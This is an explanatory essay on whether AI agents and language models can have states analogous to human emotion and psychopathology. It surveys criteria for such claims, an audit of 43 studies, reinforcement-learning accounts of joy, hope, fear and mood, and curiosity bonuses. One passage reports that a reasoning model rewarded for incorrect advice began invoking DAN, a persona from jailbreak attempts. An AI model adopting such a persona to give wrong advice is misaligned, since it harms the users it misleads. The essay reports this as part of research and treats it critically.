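In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire that clinicians use to measure anxiety. Given only the questions, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After reading an account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high range. When the text of a relaxation exercise followed the account, the score fell to between the two. Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the fall to the relaxation exercise.

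A sceptic would reply that GPT-4 had been trained on many accounts of what people say after a trauma and after relaxing, and that it continued the text accordingly. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) call this the extrapolation explanation, and in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* they work out what it would take to answer it. The explanation doesn't arise for a laboratory rat that stops trying to escape shocks, because the rat can't have learned the behaviour from written accounts of learned helplessness.

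How a state arises in the machine therefore matters, and it can arise in three ways. It is induced by description when the input names, describes or shows it, as a trauma story does. It is induced by consequences when it results from the outcomes of the machine's own actions and nothing in the input describes it. It is induced by perturbation when an experimenter changes the network directly.

An experiment on people shows that similar behaviour can hide differences in how it is produced. Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person get shocked, and others were told that a shock would follow. When the face was plainly visible, all three groups showed the same change in the skin's electrical conductance. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the people who had been shocked or had watched someone else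 get shocked still responded.

Schulz and Scheuber's standard has three criteria, adapted from psychiatry and animal research. A study meets the *cause criterion* by showing that the machine's history changed it. The best comparison is with an identical copy without that history. Researchers also need to establish whether they changed what the machine can do or what it tends to do, and whether the change lasts. GPT-4's "anxiety" would disappear in a new conversation without the trauma story, but a change produced by further training would persist because it is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

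The *alternatives criterion* requires researchers to rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people. Extrapolation is the most important of these for language models, but others include a questionnaire that doesn't measure in a machine what it measures in people, or a model that favours whichever answer comes first. The behaviour might also come from a character the model learned from text, even when no description appears in the input. When researchers rewarded one reasoning model for giving incorrect advice, its written reasoning began to mention characters such as DAN, a rule-breaking persona from attempts to get around chatbots' safety training. Schulz and Scheuber suggest ruling out this explanation for a reward-induced state by running the same procedure on a model that has never learned from language.

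The *correspondence criterion* applies when someone claims that a machine has a particular human process. Competing theories of that process often predict the same behaviour, as two theories of learned helplessness did for decades, so the researcher needs an experiment for which they predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of compulsive behaviour. Some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for a reward after learning that it is now worthless. They may have a poor grasp of which response earns which reward, or their habits may be too strong. An experimenter could train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, then make the reward worthless. If habit is the cause, only the long-trained copy should keep responding. It should also retain what it learned about which response earns which reward, and it should stop responding if the experimenter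 silences the pathway that links the cue to the response.

In Schulz and Scheuber's test for extrapolation, language models from other developers read the inducing text, are told what the experimenter will measure, and predict the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the effect, the experiment can't distinguish a state from a continuation of the text. When the change is in the weights, there is no input for the forecasters to read, so the researcher instead uses a "told copy", which is the untrained model given the training history as text. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, a description of the training would have been enough to produce the behavior.

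Schulz and Scheuber ran the forecast on the GPT-4 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which all reported not knowing the study, correctly predicted that the score would rise after the trauma stories and fall after the relaxation texts, and by how much. The forecasts were less accurate for individual stories. In new runs, the rise and the fall appeared in all four models they tested, but the fall that the original study had found after a vacuum-cleaner manual did not. Claude's score repeatedly fell further after relaxation than in any of the forecasts. Schulz and Scheuber regard this result as a starting point for examining the model's internals, not as evidence of an emotional state.

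A successful forecast isn't evidence that GPT-4 lacked an anxiety-like state, because a model that had one would presumably give the same answers. Anyone can likewise predict that a shocked crab will leave its shelter, and that doesn't rule out an internal state in the crab. But the forecast does remove the questionnaire's value as evidence. In a similar study by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness text lowered models' emotion ratings by more than half even when nobody had induced an emotion in them.

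### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Eleven fully met the cause criterion. Another 25 partly met it, typically because they compared the machine with an identical copy but measured only a score. No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to exclude extrapolation. Thirteen studies reported data that supported an alternative explanation. Three studies tested a named theory against its rivals, but none of the tests was conclusive.

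Schulz and Scheuber classed 27 of the induced states as untested against extrapolation, meaning that the studies had not checked whether extrapolation could explain them. They called the remaining nine states machine-native, meaning that extrapolation could not explain them and no theory of a human process had yet matched them. Six of the nine were in agents that learned by trial and error. Seven studies induced no state.

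The routes explain much of this pattern. Of the 25 studies of emotion and mental disorder in language models, 14 used description alone and none used consequences alone. Researchers who use emotional terms have thus mostly relied on description, which gives the results that are hardest to interpret. Those who study trial-and-error agents have a better route but seldom test a theory of a human process. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, coded the studies and agreed on the class of 41 of them, but no human has checked their coding. The 43 studies include a preprint by Schulz, which the audit also rates as untested.

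The correspondence criterion is stricter than a test for an analogue needs to be. An analogue of anxiety must serve the same function as anxiety, but it may do so through a different computation, so a machine could fail this criterion and still have an analogue. The cause and alternatives criteria still apply, because a state must exist to serve any function.

### Does a shared ancestor matter?

The philosopher Paul Griffiths would object to looking for "emotion" in machines at all. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind*, he compares emotion to jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that a chemist has to explain separately. "Emotion" likewise covers several kinds of state, including affect programs, which are brief, automatic and coordinated reactions found across cultures, and "socially sustained pretences", in which people act out a role that their society provides.

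Griffiths judges a scientific category by whether findings about some members extend reliably to the rest, as *Emotions and Natural Kinds* explains. He argues that common descent makes this possible for psychological traits. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologues, traits that both species inherited from a common ancestor. Someone who knows the bones of the arm can predict the bones of the wing, even though only the wing is used for flying. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing are both used for flying, but the anatomy of one reveals little about the anatomy of the other.

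Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, asks whether what a machine essentially is conflicts with what an emotion essentially is. If common descent is part of the essence of an emotion, no machine can have human fear, because no machine shares an ancestor with us, and experiments can't change that.

Functionalists reply that we can recognise and study a state by what it does. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Emotions Are Functional States*, treat emotions as a class of states that is continuous across animal species and has a characteristic set of properties. Wings also support their case, because the same laws of lift apply to bats, butterflies and aeroplanes. A shared function therefore allows some predictions, those that follow from the problem being solved. If an agent had a state that served the same function as fear, we could expect it to give up some reward for safety, but we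 would have no reason to expect a racing heart or any other feature of fear that comes from our ancestors' bodies.

Function is therefore the right basis for calling something an analogue, but Griffiths's argument limits what we can infer from the analogy. Language models complicate both positions because they may have learned human peculiarities from our writing that neither common descent nor having faced the same problem would explain.

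### Scoring an agent that avoids a square

A reward-trained agent moves around a grid. For each square it stores one number, its estimate of the reward for stepping there. It moves to the neighbouring square with the highest number, breaking ties at random. All the numbers start at 0, and each correction moves an estimate by a tenth of the error. When the agent steps onto a trap, it loses 10 points, and the trap's number drops to −1. The neighbouring squares are still at 0, so the agent goes around the trap from then on.

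| Test | What the experimenter does | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Inspects the code and the training | The designer set the penalty, but nobody wrote in the avoidance and there was no text | Induced by consequences |
| Scalability | Gives a second copy a loss of 100, then sets the estimate for the only way round to −5 in both | The first agent (−1) crosses the trap, while the second (−10) goes round | Pass |
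| Valence | Replaces the loss with a gain of 10 | The agent seeks out the square | Pass |
| Persistence | Moves the agent to another part of the grid straight after the loss | The stored number remains, but the agent behaves as usual | Partial |
| Generalization | Offers a different, unfamiliar square | The agent is no warier than before | Fail |
| Intervention | Resets the trap's number to 0 | The agent will step on the trap again, and nothing else changes | The number causes the avoidance but controls only that |
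| Cause | Runs an identical copy that never met the trap, many times | The copy crosses the square about as often as any other | Met |
| Alternatives | Starts the agent on the far side of the trap | It still avoids the square, so it didn't merely learn to avoid a direction | One alternative excluded |
| Correspondence | Compares theories of fear that make different predictions | Nobody has run such a test | Not tested |

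The agent would also pass a simple version of Broekens's extinction test. If the experimenter removes the trap and repeatedly forces the agent onto the square, its estimate rises from −1 to −0.9, then to −0.81, and so on towards 0. Any running average would do the same, so passing the test adds little evidence of a shared function. Without being forced, the agent might keep avoiding the square and never learn that the trap had gone.

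The agent has learned to avoid something, and we know which number causes it to do so. This is not an analogue of fear as Anderson and Adolphs describe it, because the number affects only one choice.

Suppose a language model plays the same game, with the result of each move appearing as text, and also avoids the square after one loss. Its own move led to the loss, but another model that read the text record would almost certainly predict the avoidance. If the experimenter starts a new conversation without the record, the avoidance disappears. The same behaviour is weaker evidence here, because extrapolation could explain all of it.

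A different reward-trained agent could score much higher. Suppose that after one loss it crossed every unfamiliar square more slowly and looked around more often, even in a new maze, and that these changes faded over the next few hundred moves. Suppose also that resetting one internal quantity removed all the changes at once, and that agents reset this way fell into more traps. Neither extrapolation from text nor a lower estimate for one square could explain those results.

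## Joy, disappointment, hope and mood as learning signals

Several researchers have proposed that the prediction error serves the function of joy and disappointment in a reinforcement learning agent. Their proposal resembles an older theory from neuroscience. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. He counts anything an animal will work for as a reward, and anything it will escape from or avoid as a punisher.

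Winning money makes you happy, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus frightens you. If an expected reward doesn't come, you get angry or frustrated if you can do something about it, and sad if you can't. If a danger passes, you feel relief. In Rolls's theory, emotions also vary with the particular reward or punisher. He estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, each with its own kind of state, so going without ice cream is emotionally very different from going without a pleasant touch. *Animal emotion* notes that the definition also allows emotion to be measured across species by how hard the animal will work.

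Rolls's theory fits a learning agent imperfectly. Designers usually combine everything an agent gains or loses into one reward, so a missed meal and a missed touch are the same loss to the agent if they reduce the reward equally. Rolls also ties emotion to actions that aim at a goal. A rat that presses a lever to get food stops once it is full, but a rat that presses from habit continues. Rolls holds that emotions are typically much weaker in the second case, because the stimulus can trigger the response directly. An agent that stores only values behaves like the rat with the habit. If its designer made the goal worthless, it would keep taking its old route until new experience had corrected the values.

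### One agent, six trials

In *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014) labelled a positive prediction error joy and a negative one distress. They labelled the value of the agent's current state hope if it is positive and fear if it is negative. To test these labels, they checked whether each signal rises and fades as the emotion does.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a door with food worth 10 points behind it. All value estimates start at zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error. On the fifth trial, the food is missing.

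| Trial | Hope in the corridor | Joy on reaching the door | Hope at the door | Food | Joy at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +4.5 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | +4.5 | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | +3.4 | 8.75 | 10 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 6.2 | +2.25 | 9.4 | 0 | −9.4 |
| 6 | 7.3 | −3.1 | 4.7 | 10 | +5.3 |

The food stays the same for four trials, but the agent's joy at getting it halves each time because the agent increasingly expects it. The agent also starts to feel some joy on reaching the door, which has never given it any points. On the fifth trial the agent gets nothing, just as it would in an empty room, yet its distress is almost as large as its joy on the first trial. On the sixth, the agent is disappointed when it reaches the door, because the corridor's value doesn't yet reflect the missing food.

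Jacobs and colleagues found similar patterns in a simulated maze. Joy faded when the same reward kept coming, and fear faded once the harm stopped. More randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear. The researchers compared this order with the development of human infants, who show joy by about three months and fear at seven or eight.

The comparison with infants is weak evidence, because hope can't come first in an agent whose values start at zero and change only through prediction errors. Psychologists predict that lower expectations reduce hope and make the eventual joy or distress more intense. Jacobs and colleagues could not confirm this in their agent, which is a more interesting result.

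### Happiness as better than expected

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the prediction error to define happiness and set aside whether the agent consciously feels anything. They don't define happiness as the reward itself, because an agent could then become happier without any change to the problem it faces. For example, adding 1,000 points to every reward in a task that never ends would make the agent much happier under that definition, but its best behaviour would stay the same.

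They split the prediction error into two parts. The *payout* is how far the present reward exceeds what the agent expected, and the *good news* is how far its estimate of future reward has improved. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. Her payout is positive, but the bad news outweighs it and she is unhappy. If she had already been certain that the plane would crash, the announcement would change little, and she would be happy about the drink.

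They prove from this definition that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Such an agent still has good and bad luck, but the two cancel out on average. They connect this to the finding that people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't explain why that usual level differs from person to person.

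Another of their proofs concerns Q-learning, a common method in which the agent estimates values as though it will always take the best action, although it still makes random moves to explore. Once its estimates are accurate, such an agent can never be happy on average, because its exploratory mistakes make it do worse than it expects. An agent whose estimates account for these mistakes doesn't have this problem. Under this definition, the choice between two standard algorithms can therefore determine whether an agent is persistently disappointed.

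The human data Daswani and Leike used did little to test their definition of happiness. In a smartphone game, 18,420 people chose between sure payments and gambles and rated their happiness as they played. Daswani and Leike's model correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, while the sum of the rewards correlated at 0.59. They call the result inconclusive. The average expected reward was close to zero, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly equal.

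Researchers also keep giving the same quantity new names. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) take the absolute value of the prediction error, average it over the last five steps and call the result "Insight". They designed it for people who teach robots and, after seeing repeated failures, wrongly conclude that the robot isn't learning. If a robot breaks a vase, it gets a large Insight score, while Jacobs and colleagues would label the same event distress.

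### Hope and fear need an imagined future

Treating value as hope or fear implies, oddly, that an agent has nothing to hope for or fear in a room where a coin toss will either gain it 10 points or lose it 10. The room's value is zero, the same as an empty room's.

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore worked with an agent that learns how its world behaves and can simulate what might come next. For each future state it imagines, it computes

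likelihood × (rewards on the way + value on arrival − value now)

with later rewards and values discounted as usual. Hope is the highest positive result and fear is the lowest negative one. In the coin-toss room, hope is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and fear is 0.5 × (−10) = −5. The agent can also report which future state produced the number, so it has something that it hopes for or is afraid of.

Moerland and colleagues tested hope with a simulated taxi that earned a point for delivering a passenger. Deliveries failed 30% of the time, but the agent had to learn this. It completed its first delivery after about 400 steps but showed no hope on later trips, because it treated success as certain. Hope appeared only after a delivery had failed, around step 500. In the corridor example, hope was highest on the fifth trial, when the agent was most certain of getting food. People don't usually hope for what they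 regard as settled, so Moerland and colleagues' version is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

To study fear, they put a slippery path beside a cliff. One version of the agent occasionally made a completely random move, and its fear rose steeply right next to the edge, where such a move could be fatal. Another version was more likely to choose actions it rated higher. It would almost never step off the cliff, but it might stray onto the slippery path, so its fear began further away. The signal thus reflected both the agent's own unreliability and the danger outside. It also depended on how much the agent simulated. Agents that looked only two steps ahead, or simulated only 15 futures, sometimes failed to detect a cliff three or four squares away.

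*Hope and Fear in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an agent playing a version of Pac-Man in which it had to reach the centre of a maze without a ghost catching it. The agent's hope peaked just before corners, not near the centre as the researchers had expected. Nobody had programmed this pattern, but it makes sense in hindsight because the agent might turn the corner and still see no ghost.

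However, these hopes and fears did not affect the agent's actions. It chose them from its ordinary value estimates, and Moerland and colleagues left the use of the new signals to future work. Without the fear signal, the agent would walk along the cliff just as before. A signal that never changes behaviour may accurately describe the agent's prospects, but it does not function as fear. Deleting prediction error would change behaviour, because the agent would stop learning.

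### Mood as momentum

Prediction errors last for one step and correct the estimate for one state. Moods last longer and spread to unrelated things, which often makes them look irrational. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argue that this spread is useful.

Eldar and colleagues give the example of an animal learning which trees bear the most fruit. In spring, every tree improves at once, so an animal that corrects its estimate for each tree separately will lag behind. After several pleasant surprises in a row, it would do better to infer that fruit is becoming more plentiful everywhere. They propose that a good mood has the same effect as this inference. It makes each new fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster, including for trees it is only now visiting. As winter approaches, a bad mood makes fruit seem worse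 than it is, so the animal lowers its expectations faster.

*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out an earlier version of the model, by Eldar and Niv, in equations. Leaving out a step that keeps mood between −1 and 1, they are

new mood = old mood + rate × (prediction error − old mood)

perceived reward = reward × f^mood

where f fixes how strongly mood colours rewards. If f is greater than 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. Suppose the mood starts at 0, the rate is 0.2, and three trees in a row each beat expectations by 0.5. Mood rises to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244. With f at 2, a fruit worth 1 at the next tree counts as about 1.18. Once expectations have caught up with the season, the surprises stop and mood drifts back to 0.

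The same loop can escalate. A good mood makes outcomes seem better, which produces more pleasant surprises and an even better mood, until expectations are so high that ordinary outcomes disappoint. Mood then falls, and the process runs in the other direction. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this could contribute to the mood swings of bipolar disorder even when the person's circumstances haven't changed.

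Some experiments support the idea that mood affects how people value rewards. Eldar and Niv had people play slot machines, then spin a wheel of fortune that won or lost them $7, then play a different set of machines with similar odds. Participants who had described themselves as emotionally unstable later preferred whichever machines they had played in the better mood. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of preference in 62 healthy volunteers who learned about pictures before and after winning or losing £7 to £9. A week on an antidepressant strengthened the effect of a win but not of a loss.

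It is less clear what mood tracks. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn if it won. These amounts changed at random, so people only had to learn how often each car won. Their happiness tracked how surprising the win or loss was more closely than it tracked the surprise in points. A standard agent's prediction error includes the points, so it matches human happiness in this task less well than a signal based only on how often each car won. This favours a functional account, but not one that simply equates joy with the agent's usual prediction error.

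Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether expectations affect mood at all. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a model of mood to several gambling datasets and found in each that prediction errors had more weight than the expected values of the gambles. An outcome is its expected value plus the prediction error, so if the two had equal weight, mood would depend only on outcomes. The extra weight on the error means that high expectations make the same outcome less pleasant.

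*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from 163 volunteers who did gambles, quizzes or puzzles. The model that best fitted their mood ratings added up recent outcomes and ignored expectations. It allowed mood to bias how people perceived outcomes, but the average effect did not differ from zero. Neither finding refutes the momentum theory. In the quizzes and puzzles, Carrillo and colleagues could only approximate what people expected, and their simulations showed that the bias is hard to estimate from ratings. The tasks also involved no explicit learning, so there was little for mood to correct. Still, the findings leave open the possibility that mood tracks how good things are rather than whether they are getting better.

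Mood is a more promising candidate in artificial agents than the raw prediction error because it has the persistence and generalization that the trap-avoiding agent mostly lacked. But a standard agent has no mood variable unless an engineer adds one. A researcher could train some agents with memory in worlds where all the trees improve together and others in worlds where each tree varies independently, then check whether a mood-like state develops only in the first group.

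### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best evidence that animals and reinforcement learning agents share a computation comes from studies of dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once a light or sound reliably preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue instead. If no juice followed the cue, firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. The corridor agent's errors change in the same way, moving from the food to the door and turning negative when the food is missing.

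Dopamine also has some connection with how people feel. Eldar and colleagues cite brain scans in which activity in the ventral striatum, which receives input from dopamine neurons, rose and fell with prediction errors and with the happiness people then reported. Broekens lists other parallels (for example, people enjoy a joke less each time they hear it), but he leaves open whether joy simply is the prediction error.

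There is good reason to doubt that dopamine signals joy. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped seeking food, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they still licked their lips as other rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward but not for liking it. If they are right, the match between dopamine activity and prediction errors is evidence about learning and motivation, and joy may depend on something else.

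More recent experiments have challenged the match between dopamine and prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times. The mice could not predict any particular drop, so the prediction error for each should not have grown, but the dopamine response did. Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from a meaningful event to find its cause. But Lechen Qian and colleagues reported in 2025 that when extra rewards weakened the link between a cue and its reward, dopamine changed in ways that this theory did not predict. A prediction-error model did predict the changes, provided it suitably represented the waiting time between trials. The two sides now disagree mostly about what the animal is predicting from, which the original prediction-error theory left vague.

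Even a perfect match would not show that optimization independently arrived at the same solution as evolution, because engineers write this learning rule into agents by hand. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the rule in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' models of how animals learn. It was still striking that neurons turned out to behave like the rule.

### Do such signals appear unprompted?

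In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, describes an agent with a fixed module that measures its present discomfort and a trainable module, the critic, that predicts future discomfort. He writes that agents of this type will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions, which will come from present discomfort or from anticipating outcomes.

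LeCun's critic is much like a value estimate with the sign reversed, and the program that avoids the cliff already has value estimates. If anticipating outcomes is enough for an emotion, machines had emotions decades ago and the claim predicts little. LeCun's agent would also plan by simulating the consequences of its actions. This makes it more like Moerland and colleagues' agent, except that its predictions would guide what it does. However, the critic would still be something its designer built in.

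A stronger test is to let a search decide what an agent should respond to, as Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto did in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They treated the reward an agent learns from as separate from its *fitness*, which is how well it does by an outside standard, much as an animal's fitness is measured by its descendants. For each of many reward functions, they let agents learn for a lifetime in a range of environments and measured their fitness. They then kept the reward function with the highest average fitness.

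In one of their worlds, food was in one place and water in another. An agent's fitness depended only on how long it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty. Water never contributed to fitness directly, but the extra reward helped the agent learn sooner how to keep itself fed. The same logic could explain why animals enjoy things such as sweetness or company, which natural selection favours only for their consequences.

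Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a similar search to test whether anything like emotional appraisal would emerge. Their agents hunted prey in small grid worlds with limited perception, so places that looked alike to an agent could require different actions. Each agent had its own reward formula, and its fitness was the amount of prey it caught. The search used genetic programming, which kept the best formulas in each generation and altered the others by making random changes and swapping parts between them.

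From the winning formulas, the researchers extracted five signals:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fitness | The outside reward the agent expects from an action |
| Value | How good the action should prove in the long run |
| Advantage | How the action compares with the best one available |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state |
| Novelty | How unfamiliar a state is, given what the agent has seen |

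They then checked whether the signals were useful elsewhere by building larger and more complex worlds based on Pac-Man. They gave agents rewards that combined the five signals in different proportions and searched for the best mix. The mixed rewards guided the agents better than the game's own rewards did.

After the search, Sequeira and colleagues compared the signals with the dimensions that appraisal theorists use, including novelty, pleasantness, relevance to one's motives, and power to cope, and found broad similarities. The search was not designed to produce emotion-like signals, and the agents had learned from no human text, so the similarities are better evidence of convergence than a formula that someone has named "fear".

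But the search started with ingredients that included how often the agent had visited a state, the estimated value of an action, and the perceived distance to a goal. A novelty signal is easy to derive from a count of visits, and value was already included. So the search selected and combined useful quantities, most of which any learning agent could compute. Matching signals to appraisals after the fact also leaves plenty of room for generous interpretation. The result would be more convincing if appraisal theorists had predicted in advance which signals should and should not emerge in each world.

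*A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* describes a neural network that was trained on unlabelled records of an agent's experience and picked out eight recurring patterns. Human observers rated these patterns in ways that fitted known emotions. This suggests that an agent's experience has emotion-like structure that people can recognise, but it doesn't show whether the patterns help the agent. The reward searches do test this, because they keep a signal only if agents that use it catch more prey.

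### Why limited agents benefit

The best reward for an agent can differ from the outcome its designer wants. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis explained why in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). An agent with unlimited computation and the right knowledge would do best by pursuing the designer's goal directly, and no other reward could improve on it. Real agents are bounded, and a different reward can compensate for what they lack. Sorg and colleagues demonstrated this for several common limits, including an inability to plan more than a few steps ahead.

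Suppose the agent is five steps from food and can look ahead only two. Every action it considers leads to zero reward, so it has no reason to go in any particular direction and may move back and forth in one corner. A small internal reward for visiting places it hasn't been lately will send it across the grid until the food comes within range. If it could look five steps ahead, it would go straight to the food, and the same internal reward might only lead it away.

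If these signals compensate for an agent's limits, they should become useless or harmful as those limits disappear, and optimization should weaken them. A signal that substitutes for planning should fade as planning improves, while one that helps with unreliable perception should survive in an agent that plans well but perceives poorly. Capable agents may still have emotions, because people usually give them harder tasks. An agent that could plan a whole board game might still be unable to plan far enough ahead to run a company. A signal's usefulness depends on the gap between the agent's abilities and what its task requires, so researchers should compare agents that differ in only one limit.

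### An agent with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would say that all these agents lack the basis of emotion. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they argue that feelings originate in homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. Events are good or bad for an animal because they affect its survival, whereas a program runs equally well however low its score falls. They therefore propose building robots from soft, vulnerable materials, with sensors throughout, so that the robots have to look after themselves.

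Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already brought part of this idea into reinforcement learning. In their 2014 theory, the designer doesn't attach a fixed reward to food. The agent has internal conditions with ideal levels, and its reward is the amount by which an event brings it closer to them:

reward = distance from the ideal before − distance from the ideal after

Suppose the ideal energy level is 100 and a meal adds 30. For an agent at 60, the meal cuts the distance from the ideal from 40 to 10, so the reward is +30. For an agent at 95, the meal overshoots to 125 and increases the distance from 5 to 25, so the reward is −20. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, when later rewards are discounted, an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its body's distance from the ideal over time. Their model reproduced an experiment in which rats that repeatedly received alcohol, which lowers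 body temperature, learned to warm themselves up as soon as a cue signaled the next dose.

This answers part of the objection. What is good for such an agent depends on its own condition, and it can act to prevent a need before it arises. It also has several needs to balance, which brings it closer to having the many kinds of reward Rolls describes. Moerland and colleagues note in their survey that homeostasis led researchers to build agents that switch between goals as their needs change.

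Man and Damasio could reply that simulated energy is just another score, because the program restarts with everything it has learned when the energy reaches zero. For the functional question, simulated energy would serve as well as real energy if running out ended the agent's chances of getting more. But the restart lets the agent learn from its own death, as the cliff program does. A better test would combine homeostasis with the search that Singh, Lewis and Barto used. Each agent would have a single life, and the reward functions of the longest-lived agents would pass to the next generation. Researchers would then check whether later agents react to falling energy before they have ever come close to running out.

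## Curiosity and exploration bonuses

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never learn the value of the others. Suppose one lever gives 1 point, another gives 10, and the agent's estimates for both start at 0. If the agent pulls the 1-point lever first, its estimate for that lever rises above 0 and it never pulls the other. Researchers call using the best known option *exploitation* and trying others *exploration*, and a learning agent has to divide its time between them.

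An occasional random move solves the problem of the levers, but it almost never works when a reward comes only after a long sequence of correct moves. If each step offers four moves and only one is right, an agent moving at random has about one chance in a trillion of getting 20 right in a row. Engineers therefore often add an intrinsic reward for reaching something new or surprising, called an exploration bonus or curiosity. This bonus changes what an agent does, unlike the hope and fear signals that Moerland and colleagues computed, so it is a better candidate for an analogue of emotion.

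### Paying for useless information

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished two kinds of exploration. Diversive exploration is a search for stimulation of any kind, as when a bored person flicks through television channels. Specific exploration is a search for a particular piece of information, as when someone reads a murder mystery to find out who the killer is. Berlyne also held that people and animals prefer moderate novelty to too little or too much. In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that this gap is unpleasant, rather like hunger. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may not notice a gap at all, so learning a little about it can make them more curious.

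People will pay to close such gaps even when the answer is useless to them. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, volunteers could find out early whether they had won a lottery but could not change the result. They chose to find out on 44% of trials, less often as the price rose, and gave up an average of 2.87% of their available winnings. People will even accept pain for such information, according to *When knowledge hurts*, which also cites evidence that monkeys give up part of an expected reward for it. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* lists a range of mammals and birds with the same preference.

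This is odd if information matters only because it helps an animal act. One explanation is that information usually does help outside the laboratory, so natural selection favoured animals that enjoy getting it, much as they enjoy sweetness. But *When knowledge hurts* also mentions relief from anxiety and the hope of good news as possible motives, so some of this behaviour may not be curiosity.

### How to compute a bonus

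The oldest method counts visits. If the agent has been in a state N times, it receives

bonus = β / √N

where β (beta) sets how much novelty is worth. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred.

Counting breaks down in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates the probability p of the current screen from the screens so far, then makes a new estimate p′ after seeing it once more. A big jump means that the screen was unfamiliar:

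pseudo-count = p × (1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If p is 1 in 10 and p′ is 2 in 11, the pseudo-count is 1, which is correct for a screen that has appeared once in ten. Because the model generalises, a slightly different view of a familiar room also counts as familiar.

Another approach rewards the agent for being wrong. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave an agent a bonus whenever it failed to predict the consequences of its own action. Predicting every pixel would have been a mistake, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze would be wrong forever. So they first trained a network to work out, from two successive screens, which action the agent had taken. That network has no reason to represent leaves. A second network then predicts the first network's description, or *features*, of the next screen:

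bonus = (η / 2) × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

where η (eta) is a scaling factor.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a stranger prediction problem. They took a network with random weights, which turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers, and never changed it. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits:

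bonus = (distance between the two networks' outputs)²

The second network predicts accurately on familiar screens and poorly on unfamiliar ones. The agent needs only the size of the prediction error, so it doesn't matter that the predicted numbers are meaningless.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, suggested in 1991 that an agent should be rewarded for getting better at prediction. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others later developed the idea for robots. Bellemare and colleagues write this *learning progress* as

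bonus = error before the new observation − error after it

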